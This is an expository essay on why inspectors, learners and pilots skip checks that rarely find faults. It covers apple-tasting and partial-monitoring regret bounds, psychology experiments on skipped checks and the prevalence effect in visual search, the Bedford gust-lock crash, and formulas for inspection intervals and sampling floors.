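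Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe a seller whose problem closely resembles the inspector's. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which. Both curves predict a 50% chance of a sale at a price of 1, so a seller who charges 1 learns nothing about which is right. A seller who always charges whatever looks most profitable for the next customer can drift toward such a price and stay there. Skipping a check is like charging that price, because the inspector learns nothing from it. The paper gives two modified policies that avoid this trap and keep the total expected shortfall below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

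Sharing records among many inspectors doesn't solve the problem if each one thinks only of the item in front of them. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models agents who arrive one at a time, see all earlier results and make one choice each. Early bad luck can lead all the later agents to avoid the better option, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of agents. With a good learning algorithm, it would grow only as the logarithm of that number.

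A few optimists reduce the loss greatly. In this model, an optimist judges each option by the highest value the evidence allows. By the 3/n rule, an inspector who judged checking this way would stop after about 300 clean checks instead of 99. Pessimists do no better than agents who take the evidence at face value.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists know the inspector's problem as "apple tasting", a name that David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long gave it in 1992. A packing plant wants to keep rotten apples off the market. Tasting an apple, the "revealing" action, shows whether it is rotten, but nobody will buy an apple with a bite in it. If the plant instead sells the apple untasted, the "blind" action, it doesn't learn whether the apple was rotten.

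Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, apply the idea to services that choose between a cheap AI model and an expensive one. If the service delivers the cheap model's answer, it never learns whether the answer was right. Asking the expensive model, which they assume is always right, costs 1 and settles the matter. With a wrong answer costing 100, theirs is exactly the running case:

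| Action | Loss if the item is sound | Loss if the item is faulty | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1 | 1 | Whether the item was faulty |
| Pass unchecked | 0 | 100 | Nothing |

Learning theorists judge a method by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of whichever single action would have been best in hindsight. If F of T items are faulty, checking them all costs T and passing them all costs 100F, so

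regret = total loss − min(T, 100F)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per item approaches that of the best single action.

No method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, even if the inspector sees every fault. Suppose the base rate is exactly 1%. The average loss is then 1 per item whether or not the inspector checks it, so every method loses T on average. But the number of faults varies by chance, so in hindsight either checking everything or passing everything will usually have been better. Among 10,000 items there will be 100 faults, give or take about 10. If there are only 90, passing everything would have lost 9,000 instead of 10,000. The average regret is about 4√T, which is 400 for 10,000 items and 4,000 for a million.

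Having a blind action doesn't make regret grow faster, apart from constant factors. In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011) studied a wide class of games in which the learner sees only a signal that depends on its action and the outcome. With two possible outcomes, and leaving aside some degenerate cases, they showed that each game is trivial (the best guarantee is zero regret), easy (regret grows as √T), hard (T^(2/3)) or hopeless (T). Apple tasting is an easy game. It would be hopeless if tasting revealed nothing, as when an inspector relies on a dead sensor.

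Apple tasting is easy because the action that reveals whether an item is faulty is sometimes the best one anyway. If faults are common, the checks that reveal this were worth making even apart from the information they gave. But an inspector who knows the base rate can keep the average loss to 9.1 per item or less by choosing the better of passing everything and stopping everything. If making a check loses more than that, the check is useful only for its information, and the game becomes hard.

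The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off. After n checks, the error in the estimated base rate is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Ignoring constants, the total loss is about n from the checks plus T/√n from decisions based on a wrong estimate. This total is lowest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million items, that is 10,000 checks, compared with 1,000 for √T. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, show that the learner loses less in hard games when losses vary little over time.

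### How often to probe

To achieve √T, an agent has to keep checking occasionally without wasting many checks. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple method called comparison probing. The agent normally takes the blind action, but before each item it starts a probe with small probability κ. During a probe it takes the revealing action and keeps a running total of how much better or worse this has been than the blind action. It ends the probe as soon as the revealing action isn't ahead.

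In the running case, checking a sound item puts the inspector 1 behind and finding a fault puts them 99 ahead. Most probes start with a sound item and end after one check. A probe that starts with a fault lasts for at least 99 more checks, and every further fault extends it by 100 checks. At a base rate of 2%, about 80% of the probes that start with a fault never end, so the inspector in effect goes back to checking everything.

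A probe that ends has wasted at most one check. If passing everything is the better policy, regret is therefore no more than the number of probes, which is at most κT on average. If checking everything is better, the inspector also loses by resting while faults get through. But there will be items at which a probe, once started, would never end. The inspector misses at most 1/κ of these on average before starting a probe at one, and each miss adds at most 99 to the regret. In total:

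regret ≤ 99/κ + κT

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove the general result for losses between 0 and 1, with an extra loss of 1 each time the agent switches actions. Their limit is 1/κ + 3κT, or 2√(3T) when κ = 1/√(3T). This is notable because the standard approach to switching costs, which treats each visit to the revealing action as pure exploration, guarantees only T^(2/3).

The best κ for the inspector, who has no switching charge, is √(99/T). With 10,000 items ahead, the inspector should start a probe on about one in ten of the items they would otherwise skip. With a million ahead, one in 100 is enough. A hundredfold increase in items raises the number of probes only tenfold, so the share probed falls but never reaches zero.

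Under Thompson sampling, the method that Grant and Leslie analyze, the agent draws a base rate at random from its current beliefs before each item and acts as if that rate were true. An inspector who started with no idea of the base rate would check the next item with probability 37% after 99 clean checks, 5% after 300 and 0.004% after 1,000. This inspector never stops checking for good, but the gaps between checks become very long. Grant and Leslie show that the method's regret, averaged over the agent's initial uncertainty, also grows as √T apart from a logarithmic factor.

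Low regret is a weaker guarantee than it may appear, because regret is measured against always taking the best single action. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% for the first half of a million items and 3% for the second. The total loss is 1 million from checking everything, 1.55 million from passing everything, and 550,000 from switching from passing to checking at the right moment. Comparison probing is guaranteed only to lose no more than about 1.02 million on average. In fact it would lose about 560,000, because each probe starts a new count, so a long clean history doesn't delay the switch to checking.

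### Bad luck, a changed base rate and invisible losses

An agent that has stopped checking and reports no faults may have been unlucky in its earlier checks. It may have been right to stop at the time, but faults have since become more common. Or it may not bear the losses from the faults it misses. These failures look the same from outside but need different remedies.

The 13.5% of inspectors who saw 99 clean checks at a base rate of 2% were unlucky. Most of them would have found a problem if they had made more checks before stopping, and occasional checks afterward would eventually have corrected the rest.

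Now suppose the base rate is 0.5%. Every inspector eventually stops checking, which is the right decision because an unchecked item costs only 0.5 on average. If a new supplier then pushes the rate to 5%, the cost rises to 5 per item, but the inspectors don't notice because they are no longer checking. More checks at the start would not have helped. An inspector who had made 10,000 checks without finding a fault, and who gave old and new results equal weight, would have to resume checking and find more than 120 faults before their estimate of the fault rate rose above 1%.

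An agent that has stopped learning may not start again when the world changes. Keskin and Zeevi found that incomplete learning can still occur when the quantity their decision-maker is trying to learn fluctuates, although not when it drifts away from the uninformative point fast enough. Their decision-maker sees a response to every action, but an inspector who skips checks sees nothing, so they won't resume checking however much the base rate changes.

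Keskin and Zeevi also show that limiting the agent's memory to recent results can prevent incomplete learning without deliberate experiments. An inspector who gradually discounted old results would become unsure of the base rate again and resume checking. A sampling floor guards against incomplete learning more directly by keeping a minimum share of checks going, whatever the results.

When the losses fall on someone else, the agent may not be making a mistake by its own standards. An inspector who bears only 5 of the loss of 100 stops checking after four clean checks, which 92% of such inspectors will see at a base rate of 2%. The other 8% would also stop if told the true rate, because it is below their break-even rate of 20%. The remedy is to change who bears the loss or make the check mandatory.

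To find out which failure has occurred, someone else can check a sample of what the agent passed. If 2% of items are faulty, 150 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. The agent's own records are less informative. A run of 99 clean checks has a 61% chance if 0.5% of items are faulty and a 13.5% chance if 2% are, so it is only weak evidence that the agent was right to stop. Showing the agent the new results is a better test, because an agent that was unlucky or out of date will start checking again, while one that doesn't bear the losses has no reason to.

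Hospitals have in effect had this test. For decades, researchers have published the rate of diagnostic errors found at autopsy, yet hospitals have performed fewer and fewer autopsies. This suggests that ignorance of the error rate is not the main obstacle, though families' refusals also play a part. *The evolution of postmortem investigation* lists cost among the reasons for the decline, along with fear of the legal consequences of a missed diagnosis, which would give a hospital a reason to avoid finding one.

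## What people do when checks rarely find anything

The inspectors in the previous sections calculated correctly, even when bad luck or missing feedback misled them. Psychologists have tested people under easier conditions, where participants see the result of every choice and bear every loss themselves. Many still skip worthwhile checks, so at least some skipping seems to come from the way people learn.

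### Skipping with full feedback

*Click Or Skip* reports four experiments by Roth, Wänke and Erev on why people skip easy checks. They give the example of a truck driver who left Turkey for Gibraltar and ended up at Gibraltar Point, a nature reserve on the east coast of England. One click on his navigation device's "show route" button would have exposed the mistake.

Study 1 imitates a car-rental contract that may contain hidden charges. Each of 48 participants, mostly students, chose between "Check" and "Continue" 100 times. On average, one trial in ten had a hidden charge. Participants who continued without checking earned 2 points if there was no charge and lost 11 if there was. Checking deducted 1 point and canceled any charge, so participants who checked gained 1 or lost 1. Both choices took the same number of clicks. Nobody told the participants the odds or the payoffs, but after every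 trial they saw what each button would have earned them.

In the terms of the running case, the check cost is 1, the preventable loss is 11 and the base rate is 10%. The break-even rate is 1/11, or 9.1%, so checking is slightly better, averaging 0.8 points per trial compared with 0.7 for continuing.

The share of participants who checked fell from 71% on the first trial to 54% on the second and 23% on the third. It averaged 41% over all 100 trials. Censored feedback can't explain the fall, because participants who skipped the check still saw every charge they had failed to catch.

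Roth and colleagues attribute this to the *underweighting of rare events*. People who learn the odds from experience tend to act as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they are, while people who read a description of the odds often do the opposite. In the model they use, a participant chooses at random on the first trial. Before each later trial, the participant recalls between one and nine past trials, picked at random, and takes whichever option did better in them on average.

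With samples this small, checking looks better than not checking only if the sample includes a hidden charge. A sample of five has a 41% chance of including one, and a sample of one has a 10% chance. The model predicts an average checking rate of 34% across the different sample sizes and the 100 trials. That is somewhat below the observed rate of 41%, but the limit of nine came from earlier experiments on other choices and was not adjusted to fit this one.

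In the running case, an inspector who learned this way would skip about nine items in ten, even though a perfect check is worth twice what it costs at the base rate of 2%. This would happen even if every missed fault came to light, because a sample of one to nine past items includes a fault less than 10% of the time. Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 would make no difference, because one fault in the sample is already enough to favor checking, and a sample with no faults gives no information about how bad a fault would be. In the theory of rational inattention, by contrast, a larger loss always makes the agent look more closely.

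Studies 2 and 3 reversed the odds, so that checking was better in nine trials out of ten but worse on average. In Study 2, which imitates looking at a text message while driving, checking earned 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. In Study 3, participants could keep looking after finding a good hotel deal, at the risk of losing it. Participants checked in 64% of trials in both studies. Neither a general reluctance to check nor a general eagerness could produce all three results.

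Study 1 is weaker evidence of a learning error than it first appears. The benchmark of 100% checking applies to someone who knows the odds, but 100 trials are too few to tell a base rate of 10% from a break-even rate of 9.1%. A participant who remembered every trial and always took the option with the better average so far would have checked only a little over half the time. The stakes were also tiny, since always checking would have earned only about 10 points (5 cents) more than never checking.

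Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024) tried simply recommending the safer option in two later experiments, reported in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*. They labeled one of two buttons "recommended default for most users." In one condition, this button prevented a 10-point loss that otherwise occurred in one trial in ten, but earned participants 1 point less in each of the other nine. When the computer selected the recommended option in advance, 90% of participants kept it on the first trial and 38% on the third. Over 100 trials, they kept it 33% of the time. Another group, for whom the recommended option was always slightly better, kept it 89% of the time.

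The location of the safer button changed at random, so participants who ignored the label would have chosen it half the time. Participants chose it less often than that because the label showed them which button to avoid. Those who responded more strongly to the previous trial were no more likely to reject the recommendation, which suggests that people were not just reacting to the last thing they saw.

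### A cheaper check or a bonus

Study 4 in *Click Or Skip* compares two ways of getting people to check more. Its 40 participants could take a gamble that won 10 points one time in ten and otherwise lost 1, decline it, or check first whether it would win. Checking deducted 0.2 points three-quarters of the time and 1.4 otherwise, an average of 0.5. On average, checking earned a net 0.5 points, gambling without checking earned 0.1, and declining earned nothing.

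After 100 trials of this, the participants played 100 trials of each of two variants, and half of the participants played the variants in the opposite order. One variant cut the cost of the check to a fifth. The other kept the cost the same and paid a bonus of 0.4 for every check, whatever it found. Both raised the average earnings from checking to 0.9. The lower cost increased the checking rate from 17.7% to 27.3%, while the bonus increased it to 60%.

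Someone who weighed average costs against average benefits would have treated the two variants alike, checking every time once they knew the odds. The variants differ in how often checking turns out, in hindsight, to have been the best choice. Without the bonus, it never does, because taking the long shot without checking would have saved the cost of the check if it was going to win, and declining it would have saved that cost if it was going to lose. With the bonus, checking is the best choice in the 75% of trials where it costs only 0.2.

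| Problem | Average gain from checking, compared with the best alternative | Trials in which checking is the best choice | Observed checking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden charges (Study 1) | +0.1 | 10% | 41% |
| Text message (Study 2) | −0.1 | 90% | 64% |
| Hotel deal (Study 3) | −0.1 | 90% | 64% |
| Long shot (Study 4) | +0.4 | 0% | 18% |
| Long shot, cheaper check | +0.8 | 0% | 27% |
| Long shot, bonus for checking | +0.8 | 75% | 60% |

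Across the six problems, the checking rate follows the third column much more closely than the second. The long shot is also better evidence of a learning error than the hidden charges are, because the odds are not close. A participant who remembered every trial would have checked the long shot about 80% of the time, even at the higher cost.

Participants may also have disliked small losses. Most checks of the long shot ended slightly below zero without the bonus and slightly above zero with it, so this dislike could explain part of the bonus's effect. It doesn't explain the result of Study 1, in which nine in ten checks earned a point and participants still preferred to skip them.

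If Roth and colleagues are right, making a check quicker will do little to encourage someone who almost never sees it find anything, because even a quick check is usually a waste. But the sample limit that best described each participant in Study 1 ranged from 1 to at least 55, so a few drew on far more of their experience than the typical participant did. Roth and colleagues also caution that the stakes are often higher outside the laboratory, and that people there often don't find out what the other choice would have led to.

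### Looking and missing

People who carry out every check can still miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. According to Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. (The second figure is close to the 26% calculated earlier for a rationally inattentive inspector at the same base rate, but that number depended on an arbitrary price of attention.)

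Other researchers have found the effect in simulated baggage searches, medical images and driving hazards. Training doesn't remove it. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. The screeners found a larger share of weapons in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Practice may have helped, since the fifth set came last, but the result suggests the screeners could have found more weapons from the start.

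The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. People found more rare targets only when the search was interrupted with short bursts of frequent targets and they were told how they had done, but this also led to more false alarms. Airports use a related method by projecting fictional threats into images of real bags.

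Most laboratory experiments have used targets that appear in at least 1% of images. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) studied rarer targets using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-rayed luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that the data covered 20 million bags. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

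Half the bags contained something forbidden, so these players had plenty of reason to stay alert. They missed the rare items because they were looking for other things. An inspector who catches many common faults may still be poor at catching a rare and more serious one, and a good overall detection rate would hide this. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Players had less practice recognizing the rare items, and some of those items may have been harder to see.

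### Why searchers miss rare targets

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong when a searcher misses a rare target. Many use signal detection theory, which separates how well a searcher can tell targets from harmless objects (sensitivity) from how much evidence the searcher needs before reporting a target (the response criterion). A stricter criterion makes searchers miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms, while a loss of sensitivity increases at least one kind of error without reducing the other.

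When targets are rare, searchers clearly adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger effects, a common sign that researchers have left weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to exclude more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data.

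A stricter criterion can be right when targets are rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that nobody should spend much energy looking for lions in Minneapolis. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a searcher should report a target when the evidence makes it more likely than not. At a prevalence of 50%, the evidence only has to be slightly more probable with a target than without one, but at 1% it has to be more than 99 times as probable. A searcher should use the same criterion in both cases only if a miss becomes 99 times as bad as a false alarm when targets are rare. In the running case, a miss is ten times as bad, so the inspector should still be stricter when faults are rare.

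Many laboratory experiments attach no stakes to either kind of error, so they can't show that the shift goes too far. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* comes closer to testing this, because it rewarded people more for finding some targets than others. Higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. That suggests people don't fully adjust for the stakes, although the rewards may have been too small to outweigh the difference in prevalence.

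A second explanation is that people stop searching too soon, deliberately or not. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rarer. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most errors to these incomplete searches.

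Fleck and Mitroff suspected, more simply, that a person who had pressed the "no target" key hundreds of times might press it again even after seeing a target. They asked 20 young adults to search for tools among pictures of toys, clothing, birds and food, and let half of them press another key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without this key missed 10% of tools when half the images contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. Participants with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10% respectively.

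Before corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, so they caught well over half of their own mistakes. Participants without the key also seemed to notice when they had missed a rare tool. They answered 161 milliseconds more slowly just after a miss than just before it, even though nobody had told them about the miss.

The experiment shows that some misses were slips of the finger, but it doesn't show that slips explain the whole effect. Each group had only ten people, and each person saw 20 tools in the 2% condition, so the rise from 4% to 10% in the group with the correction key could be real even though it was not statistically significant.

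Other evidence counts against slips as the main cause. Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. They slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have been distracted by watching the clock, or may have waited before starting to search. Wolfe and Van Wert then tested the opposite case. If people make mistakes by rushing their most common answer, they should also rush when nearly every bag contains a target. In an abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), they report that false alarms rose when 98% of bags contained a target, but that people did not give the common answer any faster. The eye-movement studies are even harder to reconcile with slips, because someone who never looked at a target can't have seen it and pressed the wrong key.

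Slips probably matter more in some jobs than in others. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per image on average. Baggage screeners take three to five seconds, but radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, which gives them much more time to avoid a hasty answer. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. More recent work has found an effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

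The latest proposed explanation for why people miss rare targets is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked people to look for a T among Ls and, after a quarter of the trials, to say whether they had been thinking about the search. Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for this, the prevalence of targets added little to most of their predictions, although they still think it has some direct effect. They analyzed data from only 60 people, relied on self-reported attention, and did not control whose mind wandered. If they are right, many misses are caused by lapses of attention rather than by decisions about how hard to look.

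### Feedback can make searchers miss more

Feedback corrected the inspectors in the previous section, who had stopped checking because of bad luck, but in visual search it can have the opposite effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, told 106 people after every trial whether they had been right. When 20% of images contained a target, they missed more targets and gave up sooner on images without one than when 80% did. For another 98 people who did the same task without feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare.

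Caruso and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies, and the criterion shifted more when people received feedback after every trial. They think this is because the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. People who get no feedback may suspect that they are missing targets, and so stay more willing to report one. But the effect doesn't require feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, but told participants before each set of trials how common the tools would be.

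The result fits the small-sample account of skipped checks, since in both cases people learn from a long series of events in which nothing was wrong. But the searchers may be learning correctly, because their feedback accurately reflects how rare targets are.

### Skipped checks in the cockpit

On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway in Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on, which holds the control surfaces still so that wind doesn't damage them while the airplane is parked. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, found that the crew had skipped the flight-control check, which would have revealed the lock. In this check, a pilot moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they will go in each direction.

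The crew had failed to do a complete check of the flight controls before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs in that airplane. Occasional forgetting can't explain such a consistent record. But a pilot who moved the controls only part of the way would probably still notice that they were locked, even though the check would count as incomplete. We therefore can't tell from this figure how often the crew had taken off without doing anything that would reveal an engaged gust lock.

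Two explanations from the previous section don't fit this case. The pilots bore the loss themselves, and their feedback was not censored, because a pilot who takes off without a check soon finds out whether the controls move. Each uneventful takeoff was accurate evidence that the check had been unnecessary that time.

That evidence could not show whether the check was worth doing. Suppose the check takes half a minute, a missed lock is always fatal, and a pilot with 40 years left to live values a minute of waiting as much as any other minute of life. The check is then worth doing if it would catch a lock on more than about one takeoff in 40 million. By the 3/n rule, 175 clean takeoffs show only that the rate of missed locks is below about 1.7%. Even a pilot who remembered every takeoff of a long career could not tell from their own experience whether the check was justified. The reason for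 doing it has to come from other people's accidents or from knowing how the airplane works.

The pilots may also have trusted other safeguards. Releasing the gust lock was an item on an earlier checklist, and a mechanism was supposed to keep the throttles almost closed while the lock was on. A crew that trusted this mechanism could have thought the flight-control check was redundant. But when investigators tested nine other G-IVs with the gust lock on, the throttles moved three to four times as far as the design intended.

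Nobody knows whether the pilots reasoned this way. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) reports that the pattern of skipped checks seemed intentional to the NTSB, but that it had little evidence of the reasons. Both pilots were dead, and they usually flew with each other, so investigators could not ask recent colleagues. The NTSB thought it likely that the crew had decided at some point to drop the check, and that skipping it then became normal. It could not establish whether they consciously skipped it on the night of the crash. It suggested "procedural drift" as an explanation, in which crews who never see a check improve safety come to think it unimportant, turn to other things, and gradually depart from the written rules.

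If the NTSB's account is right, the crew might have decided to skip the check long before, perhaps for poor reasons, and then followed a habit, so asking whether the last skip was rational may be the wrong question. They may never have reconsidered evidence that would have changed their original decision, because nothing prompted them to revisit it.

The crash led the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how common the problem was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews performed only part of the required check before 15.62% of flights and none of it before 2.03%. The Bedford crew were therefore unusual in how consistently they failed to complete the check, but many other crews sometimes did the same.

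The data came from recorders on aircraft whose operators monitor their flights, and only about 1% of business operators do so. Crews who know someone may look at their data probably check more carefully than others, so the rate of skipped checks across the industry may be higher.

A recorder shows how far a control surface moved, but not why it stopped there. A pilot who made a partial check may have been interrupted, moved the rudder slightly less than the standard required, or decided that half a check was enough. Some pilots may have misunderstood the requirement, since the project team noticed that manufacturers describe the check in different ways. The NBAA blamed complacency and a lack of discipline, but its data don't show whether pilots failed to complete the check for those reasons or because they forgot, were confused, or had weighed the check and decided it wasn't worth the time.

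Before the crash, crews skipped the whole check on an average of 2.80% of flights. After the crash and the NTSB's preliminary report, the average was 1.47%, but by the end of 2015 the rate had risen back to about 2%. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly. This pattern would make sense if news of a fatal accident made some crews take the danger seriously for a while. But the rate had already varied a lot before the crash, reaching 6.29% in January 2013. The published averages also don't track individual crews, so we can't tell whether the same pilots started checking and then stopped again.

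## How often to check for faults that arise by chance

The Bedford pilots could not have learned from their own flights whether the flight-control check was worth doing. Someone with records from thousands of aircraft could estimate how often controls jam and set a schedule for everyone. The best schedule depends on how long a fault keeps causing damage. A faulty part on a production line causes one loss, while a backup generator that fails stays broken until somebody tests it.

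The calculations assume that faults arise by chance, that checking doesn't change how often they occur, and that every check costs the same and finds any fault present. If these assumptions are wrong, the best checking frequency can change a great deal.

### One-off faults

Suppose an inspector knows the base rate p and checks a share s of the items. Then

average cost per item = sc + (1 − s)pL

The cost is a straight line in s, so it is always lowest at one end. The inspector should therefore check every item when the base rate is above the break-even rate, and none when it is below. At a base rate of 2% in the running case, checking half the items costs 1.5 per item, compared with 1 for checking them all. At 0.5%, checking half costs 0.75, compared with 0.5 for checking none.

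The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming called for this "all-or-none" rule in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells his example of a television maker whose costs had the same ratio as in the running case. Testing a circuit cost $0.30, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30. Only 0.015% of circuits were bad, far below the break-even rate of 1%, but the company tested every one. It lost about $0.30 on each circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 of them. In another of Deming's examples, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. Its error rate of 0.1% was twice the break-even rate, so it should have checked every transaction.

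Deming's rule applies only when the base rate is stable. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* defines a process as in control if every item has the same probability of being faulty and the items are independent. If the items aren't independent, checking one also gives information about others, so checking only some of them can be best. For example, testing three circuits from a reel may show whether the whole reel is bad.

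### Failures that stay hidden

Some failures cause no immediate trouble. Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues, in work with Airbus, cite an aircraft's alarm devices and backup components, which can fail without interrupting a flight. Inspectors must therefore decide how long to wait between checks.

Suppose such a device fails h times a day on average, each day of undetected failure costs m, and the inspector checks it every T days. The checks cost c/T per day. A failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so it lasts T/2 days on average before the inspector finds it. In total:

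cost per day = c/T + hmT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

best interval = √(2c/(hm))

With c = 1 and m = 50:

| Failures per day (h) | Best interval | Share of time the device is dead | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 days | 1% | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 6.3 days | 0.3% | 0.32 |
| 0.0001 | 20 days | 0.1% | 0.10 |

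When the failure rate falls a hundredfold, the interval between checks grows only tenfold. For one-off faults, the same fall in the base rate, from 2% to 0.02%, would take the inspector from checking everything to checking nothing. The difference arises because an undetected failure keeps costing 50 a day until someone checks. Stopping checks altogether makes sense only when the device will soon be retired. At the lowest failure rate in the table, a single check is worthwhile if the device has more than about 28 days of service left.

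*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same formula as an approximation to an exact solution. The exact intervals here are 1.99 and 19.99 days, so the approximation is very good when failures are rare. The chapter also notes that the formula has the same form as a classic result for how often a shop should reorder stock, with the cost of placing an order in place of the cost of a check.

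The inspector doesn't need to know the failure rate h precisely. If the interval is r times the best one, the cost is (r + 1/r)/2 times the lowest possible cost. An estimate of h that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which raises the cost by only 25%. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the cost is about five times the minimum.

For a backup generator, m depends on how often the power fails. If a power cut comes every 100 days on average and costs 5,000 when the generator is dead, each day of undetected failure costs 50 on average. When nobody can agree on the cost of a failed backup, *Inspection Policies* suggests choosing the longest interval that keeps the chance of a dead generator during a power cut below a fixed limit. This gives a very different schedule, because the interval is inversely proportional to h. With a limit of 1%,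 it is about 2 days when h is 0.01 and 200 days when h is 0.0001. If a day of undetected failure does cost 50, the 200-day schedule costs five times as much as the 20-day one. Lienhardt and colleagues combine the two approaches by minimizing maintenance cost subject to a limit on risk.

A device that wears out needs more frequent checks as it ages. In one of the chapter's examples, the failure rate rises steadily and a typical device lasts around 500 hours (the time unit is arbitrary). The best schedule has its first check after 206 hours and its second 102 hours later. By the fourteenth check, the gap between checks is down to 47 hours.

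Imperfect tests can shorten or lengthen the best interval, as two tests that each catch half of failures show. If each test has an independent 50% chance of finding a given failure, the 20-day interval shrinks to about 11.5 days, because the inspector may need several attempts. If half of failures are of a kind the test can never find, the interval grows to 28 days, because the test has only half as many failures to catch. The undetectable failures keep causing damage until something else reveals them. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that take time and can fail. Testing can also cause wear, and *Optimal Inspection Schedules for Failure Detection in a Model Where Tests Hasten Failures* works out schedules for devices that become more likely to fail with each test.

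### A floor for a base rate that may jump

A worn tool or other hidden failure can push a production line's base rate far above 1% after the inspector has rightly stopped checking. The sampling floor guards against this, but the inspector must choose what share of items, ε, to keep checking.

Suppose the inspector picks these items at random and goes back to checking everything after finding one fault. Each faulty item has a probability ε of being in the sample, so about 1/ε faults get through before the inspector finds one. This number doesn't depend on how far the base rate jumps. With a 1% sample, the inspector finds a fault after about 5,000 items if the new rate is 2%, and after about 200 if it is 50%, but roughly 100 faults get through in both cases.

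If jumps come once every N items on average, then

cost per jump = εNc + L/ε

The first term is the cost of sampling while nothing is wrong, and the second is the damage before the first find. Their sum is lowest when

best sampling floor = √(L/(cN))

In the running case, with a jump every million items, the best floor is √(100/1,000,000), or 1%. Over those million items, the inspector's 10,000 checks cost 10,000 and the 100 missed faults cost another 10,000, while checking everything would cost a million. If jumps come every 10,000 items, the best floor rises to 10%, and if they come every 100 items or fewer, the inspector should check everything. A floor twice or half the best one again costs only 25% more, so a rough guess at N is good enough.

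(Comparison probing, described earlier, gives nearly the same answer for a million items because it balances the same two costs.)

The formula assumes that the check is perfect, that the new base rate lasts, and that each result arrives before the next item goes out. It also assumes that finding one fault is good evidence that the base rate has jumped. A test that flags 5% of sound items would raise about 500 false alarms in 10,000 checks, so the inspector would have to confirm each fault before acting on it.

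Faults with a shared cause can break these assumptions. If a bad batch of glue spoils 50 items in a row and then runs out, a 1% sample has a 61% chance of missing all 50. Even if the inspector finds one, the rest of the batch may already have gone out, so full checking would start too late. When a company releases a faulty software update to all its customers at once, every copy can cause damage before the first check result comes back. In such cases the inspector should sample from each batch before releasing it. The sampling manual from NAPPO, the North American plant protection body, has a separate method for pests that occur in clusters.

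Shared causes also make backups less reliable. Suppose a hospital has two generators, each of which is dead 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are dead about 0.0001% of the time. If instead a tenth of the failures come from contaminated fuel that stops both generators, both are dead about 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often.

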